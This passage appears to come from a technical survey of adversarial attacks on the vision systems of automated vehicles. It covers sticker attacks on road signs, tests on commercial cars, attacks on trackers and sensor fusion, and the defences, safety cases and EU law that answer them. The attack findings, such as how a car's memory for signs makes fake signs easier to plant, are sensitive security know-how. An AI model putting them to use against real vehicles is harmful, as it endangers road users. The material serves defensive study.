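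A system can require several alarms in a row before it responds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, however, so a false alarm in one frame is likely to recur in the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 87 runs of three or more every hour, compared with about one every nine hours if false alarms were independent. Waiting for confirmation also delays the response, and an attacker who evades the detector on every third frame never triggers a response.

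### When an extra check helps

The most useful checks draw on information that the perturbation does not affect. All the detectors above start from the same altered image, so the attacker can account for all of them when computing the perturbation. Earlier frames or a second sensor can supply separate evidence, provided the attacker cannot alter them in the same way.

Checks such as feature squeezing also help when an attacker must query the system to learn about it, because failed attempts can raise alarms that the operator counts. Counting alarms would do little against an attacker who trains a similar classifier and detector offline and submits only the finished image.

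A detector's usefulness also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Rejecting an image prevents a wrong label but does not supply the right one. A hospital can pass a rejected scan to a radiologist, while a car on a motorway needs a fallback that is safe at speed. Attackers can also trigger the fallback deliberately. In Carlini and Wagner's merged network, they can make the detector reject a harmless picture simply by choosing "adversarial" as the target class.

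## Cameras, video frames and other sensors

A vehicle can compare the many frames its camera records each second. It may also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, and can compare their readings with the camera's. Altering an object in the scene is harder than editing an image file, but the altered object then appears in every frame and in front of every sensor.

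### From an image file to a road sign

A stop sign about 76 cm high, seen by a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, is about 126 pixels high at 10 metres and 32 at 40 metres. Each pixel at 40 metres therefore averages roughly 16 of those recorded at 10 metres. If a fine pattern randomly raised or lowered each of those 16 values by 8 brightness steps, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 2 steps. Viewing the sign from 60 degrees to one side halves its apparent width, which squeezes the pattern. Sunlight, shade and the camera's exposure also change the pattern's brightness and colours.

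*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes three more limits: printers do not reproduce every colour accurately, cameras may not register very small differences, and an attacker cannot control what appears behind a sign. Noise reduction, compression and resizing in the car's image processing can also remove fine detail.

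A pattern that survives all this usually has to be coarse and high in contrast, which makes it visible, so attackers try to make it look ordinary, like graffiti or dirt. A black sticker on a white letter can change pixel values by well over 100 steps, so a robust accuracy measured at 8/255 does not apply to it. To make a pattern work from many positions, attackers optimise it over many views at once, a form of expectation over transformation.

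### The stop-sign study

Early researchers disagreed about whether physical attacks would work. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues were the first to demonstrate one, in 2016, using printed pictures, but Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view. Eykholt and colleagues responded by testing attacks on real road signs.

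The researchers attacked two small classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign with 91% accuracy. The other, trained on a German dataset with US stop signs added, was 95.7% accurate. The attacker knew each network's weights and wanted it to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. One attack covered the whole sign with a subtly altered poster, and the others added black and white stickers. The researchers photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They then filmed some of them from a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and classified every tenth frame.

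| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs given the chosen label | Video frames given the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German dataset | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames. Here, a vote over all the sampled frames would have returned the speed limit, because the same stickers caused the misclassification at most distances. But the classifier was not always confident. In one photograph of the abstract stickers, it gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

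The main limitation is that the researchers cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. When they used partly random crops, the share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although 90% and 100% still received some wrong label. A car also has to detect a sign before it can classify it. Lu and colleagues found that these stickers did not fool leading detectors of the time, but Eykholt's group later extended the attack to YOLO, a widely used detector.

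### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. For several years, each such claim was based on a single car model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four models from four popular brands. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

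The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, making five car-sign pairs. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, including a version of the Eykholt group's attack. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two public detectors and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. Three attacks, two source detectors and five pairs make 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), on a sunny rooftop car park.

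The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign. The other two hid it in all three runs, and both involved the stop sign and the car that could read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

The attacks' average success rate on these cars is low, but the individual results are less certain. An attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition. That figure is better treated as a generous estimate than as a minimum, because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

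### Memory for signs

Wang and colleagues then found that some of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment, even after a full minute. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds after it disappears from view.

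This kind of memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. To hide one, the attack must succeed throughout the approach, because a single good look is enough for the car to store it. To create a false sign, the attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability fⱼ. Wang and colleagues estimate the overall success rates as

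hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign 96.9%. They applied the formulas to physical tests on public detectors whose weights the attacker knew:

| Hiding attack | Average success over 0–30 metres | Estimate for a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
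| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 stickers hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Wang and colleagues used the same formulas to estimate that SIB's false sign would succeed 87.6% of the time.

The formulas multiply probabilities as if the stretches were independent. But the light, the print and the network stay the same throughout one approach, so successes probably cluster. A hiding attack would then do better than the formula predicts, and a false sign somewhat worse. Memory cannot explain every failed attack on the commercial cars, because the one car without memory resisted all six patterns, while the car that two patterns fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably mattered as well.

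A later field test fits the prediction about false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake signs on two commercial cars from leading brands. The researchers drove each car past the sign ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The researchers recorded what appeared on the dashboard or central screen, so the results do not show whether either car would have braked.

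Other recent physical tests are smaller. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed signs with altered edges from several distances and angles and reported some success, but it printed the signs on A4 paper, so they were much smaller than real ones.

### Tracking an object through video

For moving objects such as cars and pedestrians, a typical tracker repeats four steps:

1. Predict where each known object will be in the next frame, based on its past movement.
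2. Match the predictions with the new detections, usually by how much their boxes overlap.
3. Treat an unmatched detection as provisional, and confirm it as a new object after matches in several frames, for example three.
4. Keep a confirmed object for a limited time if it disappears, then delete it.

A common measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal size are 100 pixels wide and one lies 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 50 of the 150 pixels they span, which gives an overlap of 0.33. A tracker that requires an overlap of at least 0.5 would treat them as different objects.

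Confirming a detection across video frames removes many random errors, since a reflection that looks like a pedestrian in one frame may be gone in the next. It does little against an adversarial pattern that causes the same error in most frames.

A brief attack can also cause errors after it ends by corrupting the object history that a tracker normally uses to bridge short gaps in detection. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes an attack called Tracker Hijacking that alters only a few frames but causes a long-lasting tracking failure. For example, suppose a car ahead stays in the same place in the image, and an attack shifts its detected box a further 20 pixels to the left in each of three frames. The tracker estimates that the car is moving left, so when the attack stops, the real box is 80 pixels from the predicted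 one. The tracker fails to match the two, follows a car that isn't there, and has to confirm the real one again.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check compares an object's label or position with other evidence. In an example from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a car sees a stop sign in three frames, and from the fourth frame an attack changes the label to a speed limit. Real signs do not change like this, so a program that compares the frames can reject the new label. A sticker that worked from the first frame onwards would not cause this switch. But in the 2017 tests, about 15% of the frames with abstract stickers were not given the attacker's label, so a check might have detected the inconsistency.

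PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether an object's label fits the shape and movement of its bounding box. For example, the label "pedestrian" is suspicious if the box has the shape and motion of a car's. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) explains that a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, predicts the class from the series of boxes alone. The system raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's label. Because the check does not use the object's texture, a pattern that changes only the label cannot fool it.

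PercepGuard's developers reported that it detected 99.0% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. *Fight Fire with Fire* tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians, and measured an F1 score of 0.781. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Attacks that also control the boxes evade PercepGuard much more often. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks systems that follow a chosen target and makes them come too close to it. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of attacks when they were designed to keep the boxes plausible over ten frames, which is lower than its reported false-alarm rate on normal scenes. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) moved the boxes only slightly, to mislead the software that predicts where other cars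 will go. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

Other checks look for contradictions over time or between cameras. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be from their earlier movement and compares this with the lidar detections. It reported a 98% detection rate for false cars, with the check running 41 times a second. *AD²* (2026) trains a network to find contradictions between three cameras with overlapping views, and between successive frames. A physical object whose appearance is misleading from every viewpoint might give all three cameras the same false evidence, leaving no contradiction between them.

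An attacker can use the car's movement to produce a consistent error. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern whose effect on the detector changes with the viewing angle. As the car moves, the detected position of an object shifts smoothly from frame to frame, so a check for sudden jumps would have little to detect. In one case study, this shift caused unnecessary braking. The researchers expect physical plausibility checks and extra sensors to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They tested a limited set of models and tracking systems, so the effect may be weaker in others.

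### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

Sign recognition usually depends on the camera alone. Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in 13 brands, and an indication that another source was also used in only one of them. Automated vehicles commonly combine several sensors to detect obstacles. A camera records colour and texture but does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance and produces a cloud of points that outlines an object's shape. Radar measures distance and speed.

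Engineers call the combination sensor fusion and classify it by the stage at which it happens, although their terms vary. *MMLF* (2024) distinguishes three forms:

- Early fusion combines the raw data, for example by adding camera colours to lidar points.
- Deep fusion, also known as mid-level or feature-level fusion, combines the internal features that networks compute from each sensor.
- Late fusion lets each sensor's network produce its own detections and then merges them.

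*Navigating Threats* (2024) gives CLOCs as an example of late fusion. One network draws two-dimensional boxes on the camera image, another draws three-dimensional boxes around groups of lidar points, and the system combines the two sets of detections. Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, also use late fusion.

The merging rule determines what happens when one sensor fails. A system that accepts an obstacle detected by either sensor misses it only if both sensors do. If each sensor independently misses 1% of obstacles, this system misses 0.01% of them. Requiring both sensors to agree raises that share to 1.99% and lets an attacker hide an obstacle by fooling just one sensor. However, accepting a detection from either sensor makes the system more vulnerable to false obstacles, because it will brake for an object that only one sensor reports.

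### One object hidden from both sensors

Engineers have long treated sensor fusion as a defence because an attack on the camera, such as a sticker, hardly affects lidar, and a laser aimed at the lidar may not fool the camera's network. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to attack both sensors at once by changing an object's shape, which alters its appearance to the camera and the positions of the lidar points.

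The researchers attacked two lidar networks from Apollo and two camera networks, one from Apollo and one used in Autoware. The attacker knew the networks' weights. The attack altered a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car by moving points on their surfaces by about 3.4 cm on average. For each tested combination of object and networks, the researchers digitally inserted the altered object into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres in front of the car. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for merging their outputs could have recovered it.

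The cone and the bench went undetected in every scene, and the toy car went undetected in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random changes of similar size to the cone succeeded only 8% of the time, so the result depended on the optimisation. Objects designed for one pair of networks also worked on another pair about 75% of the time.

The physical evidence is more limited:

| Test | Sensors | Result with the altered object | Result with the normal object |
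|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size 75 cm cube, real vehicle | Lidar only | Detected in 1 of 108 frames | Detected in 84 of 99 frames |
| Traffic cone at about one-seventh scale | Camera and lidar | Hidden from both at 18 of 20 positions | Detected at 19 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulator, 30 km/h | Simulated camera and lidar | Collision in 100 of 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

For cost and safety reasons, Cao and colleagues did not test a complete automated vehicle on a road. The small-scale test used real sensors but a model road, and the simulator used a digital cone. Together, the tests make it plausible that one object can defeat both sensors, but they do not measure the success rate in real traffic.

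Simple defences helped only partly. Smoothing the inputs with a median filter lowered the attack's success rate for the cone to 66%, and retraining one camera network on altered objects lowered the rate for the bench to 69%. The attack was not designed to counter the filter, so an attacker who adapted to it might regain some of the lost success.

This is a common-mode failure, and using sensors that work on different physical principles did not prevent it. Camera and lidar record different properties of the cone, but both depend on its shape, and both networks were vulnerable to small changes to that shape.

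### Attacks through the camera alone

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an attacker needs to affect the lidar. In a network that merges features early, misleading camera features can change the merged result, even though lidar contributes more to three-dimensional detection, because the network has learned to rely on both sensors.

They tested six fusion networks and, for comparison, the camera-only BEVFormer on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving sensor recordings. The attacker could compute gradients through each network and add a printed pattern, called a patch, to the scene. One attack placed the patch on the road to hide anything nearby, and the other placed it on a particular object. The first two columns of figures give mean average precision (mAP), an overall measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1. The last two give the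 network's average confidence score for the target object.

| Network | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
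| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patch on the road seriously affected only the two BEVFusion networks. The other networks were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves, so a patch elsewhere had almost no effect. The road attack also assumed that the victim's car was standing still, for example at a junction.

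A patch on the object worked against all seven networks. It lowered the target's average score from 0.728 to 0.156 across the six fusion networks, while detection of other objects hardly changed. Lidar provided a little protection, as the score fell by 69% to 89% in the fusion networks and by 90% in the camera-only one. A lower score means a missed object only if it falls below the threshold the system uses.

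For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed people crossing a closed road with and without a patch nearby. They inserted these pictures into 30 frames of the dataset and kept the original lidar data. With the patch, the average score for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The camera and lidar data therefore came from different events, and no car was driving.

### The cost of an attack and the case for late fusion

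The evidence supports the argument that fusion makes attacks harder when they target both sensors. Cao and colleagues needed a specially shaped object and knowledge of both networks, and they note that printing a one-metre cone requires an industrial 3D printer. Earlier attacks on lidar used lasers and light detectors to inject false points. Against networks that merge features, however, Cheng and colleagues needed only a printed patch, so the added difficulty depends on how the system combines its sensors.

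Late fusion can contain the effect of a single fooled sensor. If a sticker hides a pedestrian from the camera but the lidar network still detects one, a rule that accepts either detection keeps the pedestrian. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) notes that late fusion can continue to work with one sensor, and Cao and colleagues likewise argue that an unattacked source can always, in principle, correct the result. Both statements describe how the design should work, but neither Cao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured how well late fusion withstands an attack on the camera alone. Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors, and Cheng and colleagues attacked networks that merge data or features.

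According to *DecoratingFusion*, however, late fusion often performs worse because it combines the least detailed information. A rule that accepts either detection also makes false obstacles easier to create. Requiring agreement for distant objects and accepting either detection for close ones would be a compromise, but an attacker who knew the rule could attack at whichever range was easier.

Adding radar gives the attacker another sensor to fool, though Cao and colleagues point out that an object's shape also affects radar reflections. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of such systems under attack. It tested five fusion methods on object detection and distance estimation and found them brittle when an attack affected one sensor or made the two disagree. The paper recommends training on attacks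 and checking explicitly whether the sensors agree. Such checks would at least let the vehicle detect and respond to some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

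## Validation and fallback in safety-critical systems

Safety engineers assume that every component will sometimes be wrong, and try to stop its errors from causing accidents. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, trace how an error in a neural network can lead to an accident. Some condition triggers a hidden weakness in the network, the network gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In one of their examples, an adversarial patch makes the network miss a stop sign, so the car may not stop.

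A network's wrong output is not always dangerous. An automated car that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign requiring a stop will still stop. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, 2020) call the network's mistake an error and a malfunction of the whole vehicle a failure. Engineers can remove weaknesses before release, or keep the remaining errors from causing failures.

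### A road-sign classifier in six layers

Suppose a car uses a camera and a convolutional network to read stop signs and speed limits. Its designers could protect it with six layers:

| Layer | What it can catch | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Missing sign types or weather, wrong labels, test images too similar to the training images | Counts for each condition, reviewed labels |
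| Robustness tests | Known weaknesses to blur, dirt or stickers | Error rates for each condition and attack |
| Formal verification | Small perturbations that attacks failed to find | Proofs for particular images and budgets |
| Run-time monitoring | Unfamiliar or implausible images on the road | Alarm rates and recorded cases |
| Independent channel | Errors that affect only the camera or its network | Measured rates of disagreement and joint error |
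| Fallback | The consequences of a detected error | Tests that the car slows or stops in time |

### Data checks

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) matches nine safety concerns to ten countermeasures, several of which deal with data. Engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work, such as certain road types and weather. They then list what the images must contain, including the effects of sensor ageing and small differences in how the camera is mounted, and check how often each item appears.

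Such a list describes scenes, but the network responds to pixel values, so Willers and colleagues recommend also analysing the raw images. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a small set of numbers, can help find gaps that nobody thought to list.

How engineers divide the data also affects the result. Suppose a test set has 10,000 video frames, 50 of each of 200 signs, and the classifier gets them all right. If the frames were independent, the test would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%. But frames of the same sign are nearly identical, so the test covers little more than 200 separate cases, which raises the limit to about 1.5%. If the training set contains frames of the same signs, even that limit is too optimistic. Willers and colleagues suggest recording test images on different days and in different places from the training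 images.

### Robustness tests

Willers and colleagues distinguish targeted tests for known problems from randomly collected field data, which can reveal unknown ones. Engineers can plan targeted tests with HAZOP, an established procedure for listing how a system might malfunction. A version for computer vision includes a catalogue of situations known to be difficult. Engineers can also search automatically for combinations of conditions that cause errors, such as low sun and a dirty windscreen. If they test on artificial images, they have to show that the results also hold for real ones.

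Tests against an attacker need a threat model. Willers and colleagues consider stickers a more realistic threat than changed pixel values, because one sticker can affect every car that passes. For this classifier, sticker attacks therefore deserve more attention than L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training can also use sticker attacks. The final test should use adaptive attacks, as the 2019 evaluation guidance recommends.

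Average accuracy can hide serious errors. If 1% of the test images show stop signs at night and the classifier misses a fifth of them, those misses lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Willers and colleagues recommend measuring errors by their effect on safety, for example by giving more weight to a sign missed in several frames in a row. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is also worse than confusing two similar speed limits.

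Other tests check for faults inside the network. In *Neural Criticality*, Diviš and Hrúz (2021) switched off one filter at a time in four ImageNet networks and recorded how the results changed for 150 images of street signs and 150 of mountain bikes. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks designed to need little computation, losing one filter could change the label. VGG16 and ResNet50V2 were much more stable. This method helps engineers find single points of failure but gives them little information about attacks. Switching off the most critical filters generally did not restore accuracy on adversarial images.

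### Formal verification

In 2020, Willers and colleagues considered only adversarial training and training with a convex outer approximation to be reasonably effective and accepted defences against adversarial examples. The second method calculates a region that contains every internal value a permitted perturbation could produce. For example, suppose a perturbation can move the input of one ReLU anywhere between −1 and 3. The possible pairs of input and output lie on a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (3, 3). The method replaces this line with the filled triangle with corners at those points, which makes the calculation much easier.

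If the correct label scores highest everywhere in the enlarged region, no permitted perturbation can change it. The result is inconclusive if another label scores highest somewhere, because the network may never reach that point. Formal methods are limited by network size, as described earlier, and Sämann and colleagues note that they also relied on assumptions that do not hold in practice. A small classifier that receives cropped images of signs is a more realistic candidate for verification than a full object detector, but a proof for small pixel changes doesn't cover stickers.

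The ordinary software around the network is easier to verify than the network itself. Suppose a decision rule receives one of 20 camera labels, one of 20 map entries and a yes-or-no alarm. A program can check all 800 combinations and confirm that the car never ignores a stop sign reported by either source.

### Run-time monitoring

The simplest monitor uses the classifier's confidence, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. One correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same number before softmax. If the logits for three signs are 4, 2 and 1, dividing them by 2 lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.63 without changing the label.

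To check the correction, engineers group predictions by confidence. If the classifier is about 90% confident in 1,000 predictions but gets 800 right, the calibration error for that group is 10 percentage points. Abrecht and colleagues point out that calibration gets worse on images unlike the training data, where a warning would be most useful. An attacker can also choose a perturbation that gives the wrong label such a large lead that the classifier's confidence in it stays high after scaling.

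Other monitors check whether the image is unfamiliar or the result implausible. Sämann and colleagues suggest detecting images unlike the training data, for example with an autoencoder, and slowing the vehicle when one appears. A plausibility check could compare a sign's apparent size with its distance. For the camera described earlier, a full-size stop sign 20 metres away is about 63 pixels wide. An object 10 pixels wide at that distance would be about 12 cm across, so it might be a picture on the back of a van.

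An attacker can also target the monitor, as with the detectors discussed earlier, so Willers and colleagues want separate evidence of its robustness. A monitor is still useful for natural changes, such as new sign designs. The car can send unusual images to a data centre, where engineers retrain the network and validate the new version before installing it. Because retraining can introduce new weaknesses, they have to repeat the robustness tests.

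### An independent channel

Sämann and colleagues propose using a slower, more robust network to check a faster one. But cars have limited computing power, and the two networks would still use the same camera image. A digital map of stop sign positions depends on neither the image nor the classifier.

A map may not include temporary signs at roadworks. If the supplier builds the map from labels reported by cars that use the same classifier, a sticker that fools the classifier can also corrupt the map.

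The designers also need a rule for when the two sources conflict. As with sensor fusion, accepting a stop sign from either source makes false stops easier to cause. For speed limits, the car could follow the lower value, but a fake sign could then make it slow dangerously to 5 km/h on a motorway, so a large conflict should trigger a more cautious response.

### Fallback

Willers and colleagues suggest that when the system detects an error, it should rely more on other sources of information, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand control to the driver. The best choice depends on the time available. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a driver who needs that long to take over would be too late to respond to a sign 100 metres away.

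Braking as a fallback also has limits. At 50 km/h, a car that slows at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. If the monitor raises the alarm 20 metres before the junction, the car has to brake at about 4.8 m/s², which may surprise the driver behind. Engineers can test the fallback by feeding false labels and alarms into the system and measuring where the car stops. The fallback doesn't help if the classifier, the monitor and the map all miss the sign, because nothing triggers it.

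### Binding law in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require redundancy. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

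Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or maximum failure rate. It requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy but does not mention robust accuracy. It lists redundancy only as a way to handle errors and faults, not as a defence against attackers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives two dates:

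- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI safety components of certain products, such as medical devices and lifts, and for AI systems that are themselves such products.

Lawmakers chose the later dates partly because the technical standards were delayed, but the duties will apply on those dates even if the standards still aren't ready. A system on the market by then generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

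Article 15 will not directly bind the road-sign classifier in a car, even after these dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the August 2028 date applies to products covered by Section A of Annex I. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, whose products are mainly governed by separate laws for each sector. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlapping rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A camera system that manages road traffic could still fall under Annex III, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists safety components in transport infrastructure as high-risk.

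For systems that Article 15 does cover, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests evidence such as documented error rates and completed robustness test reports. Its checks have yes-or-no answers, so a report could satisfy one even if the test used a weak attack. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the legal provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

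### Voluntary standards and guidance

Standards and technical guidance are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They cover different parts of the problem:

- ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken processor or a software bug. It does not cover a fault-free network that misreads a sign.
- ISO 21448 covers that case, which it calls safety of the intended functionality. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use.
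- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI safety in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues say that their approach of organising the analysis around safety concerns influenced it.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with people in aviation. It asks developers to define the operating conditions and show that they controlled the data and training process.
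- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. It classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks and provides common terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities, but no pass mark for a vision system.

### Failure probabilities and attackers

Safety engineers often calculate risk by multiplying exposure (how often a dangerous situation occurs) by severity (how much harm it can do). When the causes are natural, they can estimate exposure from recorded driving, but an attacker can change exposure at will, for example by putting a rare pattern on a sign that many cars pass.

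A car that checks its camera against a map of stop signs is still vulnerable at signs the map lacks. Suppose the camera and the map each miss one stop sign in 1,000 and their errors are independent, so that both miss the same sign only once in a million. In a region with 10,000 stop signs, the map still lacks about ten. An attacker who finds one of these and covers it with an effective sticker defeats both channels for every car that passes. The one-in-a-million estimate doesn't account for this, even if both error rates are correct, because it assumes that failures coincide only by chance.

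Past experience is also a poor guide to how often attacks will occur. A year without one may mean that the system is secure, or only that nobody has tried. A newly published method can quickly make an attack easier. Security engineers therefore usually start by assessing what an attacker can do and how much effort it takes.

### A safety case for the road-sign classifier

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sämann and colleagues call it an assurance case and include both statistical results and records of the design process as evidence. For the road-sign classifier, the argument could treat natural errors and attacks separately:

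1. For natural errors, estimate how often the camera and the map fail, separately and together, and compare the result with the tolerable accident rate. The amount of test data needed can be enormous, as the earlier estimates for automated driving showed.
2. For attacks, state the threat model. For example, the attacker knows the network and can put stickers on signs, but cannot edit the map.
3. Assume that such an attack takes place. Argue that the car still obeys the sign, or detects a problem and slows down in time.
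4. Support this claim with adaptive attacks on the whole system, from the printed sticker to the brakes.
5. Give separate evidence for the assumptions, such as the security of the map, and keep checking them after release.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack, so the third step uses a conditional claim instead. One repeatable attack within the threat model disproves this claim, whereas a single natural error only changes an estimate. Willers and colleagues describe a similar approach by Burton and colleagues, whose "safety contracts" guarantee certain behaviour as long as stated assumptions hold.

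A safety claim that relies on the map fails at any stop sign missing from it, even if the average error rate is very low. Designers could make the car slow down at every junction without reliable map data, or limit its operational design domain to roads with complete maps. Either change would make the car less useful, but the safety case would no longer depend on attackers failing to find gaps in the map.

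### What critics find missing

Sämann and colleagues criticised the 2019 version of ISO 21448 because it considered machine learning only where a human driver supervises the system, and gave little technical detail. Diviš and Hrúz objected that neither this version nor ISO 26262 defined a validation process or metrics for neural networks. They also cited Salay and Czarnecki's estimate that only 40% of existing automotive verification and validation methods can be transferred to machine learning. These criticisms predate ISO/PAS 8800 and the full edition of ISO 21448, so they may not apply to current standards.

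Other critics doubt the measurements. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how systems perform under real attacks. He also cites his group's 2023 survey, which found that computer-vision models fell far short of safety-critical standards. The survey compared failures under deliberate attack with limits on the failure rate in operation, so it describes a worst case rather than the accident rate to expect on the road.

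Abrecht and colleagues say that no test can reveal every unwanted property of a network, so a safety case also has to account for the risk that remains. Willers and colleagues found no general way to decide when a countermeasure is good enough. If stickers still fool a road-sign classifier in 2% of approaches, for example, engineers can't decide from the test result alone whether to release the car. Willers and colleagues want the industry to agree on thresholds for what is good enough through standards, because in many cases nobody can derive them mathematically.
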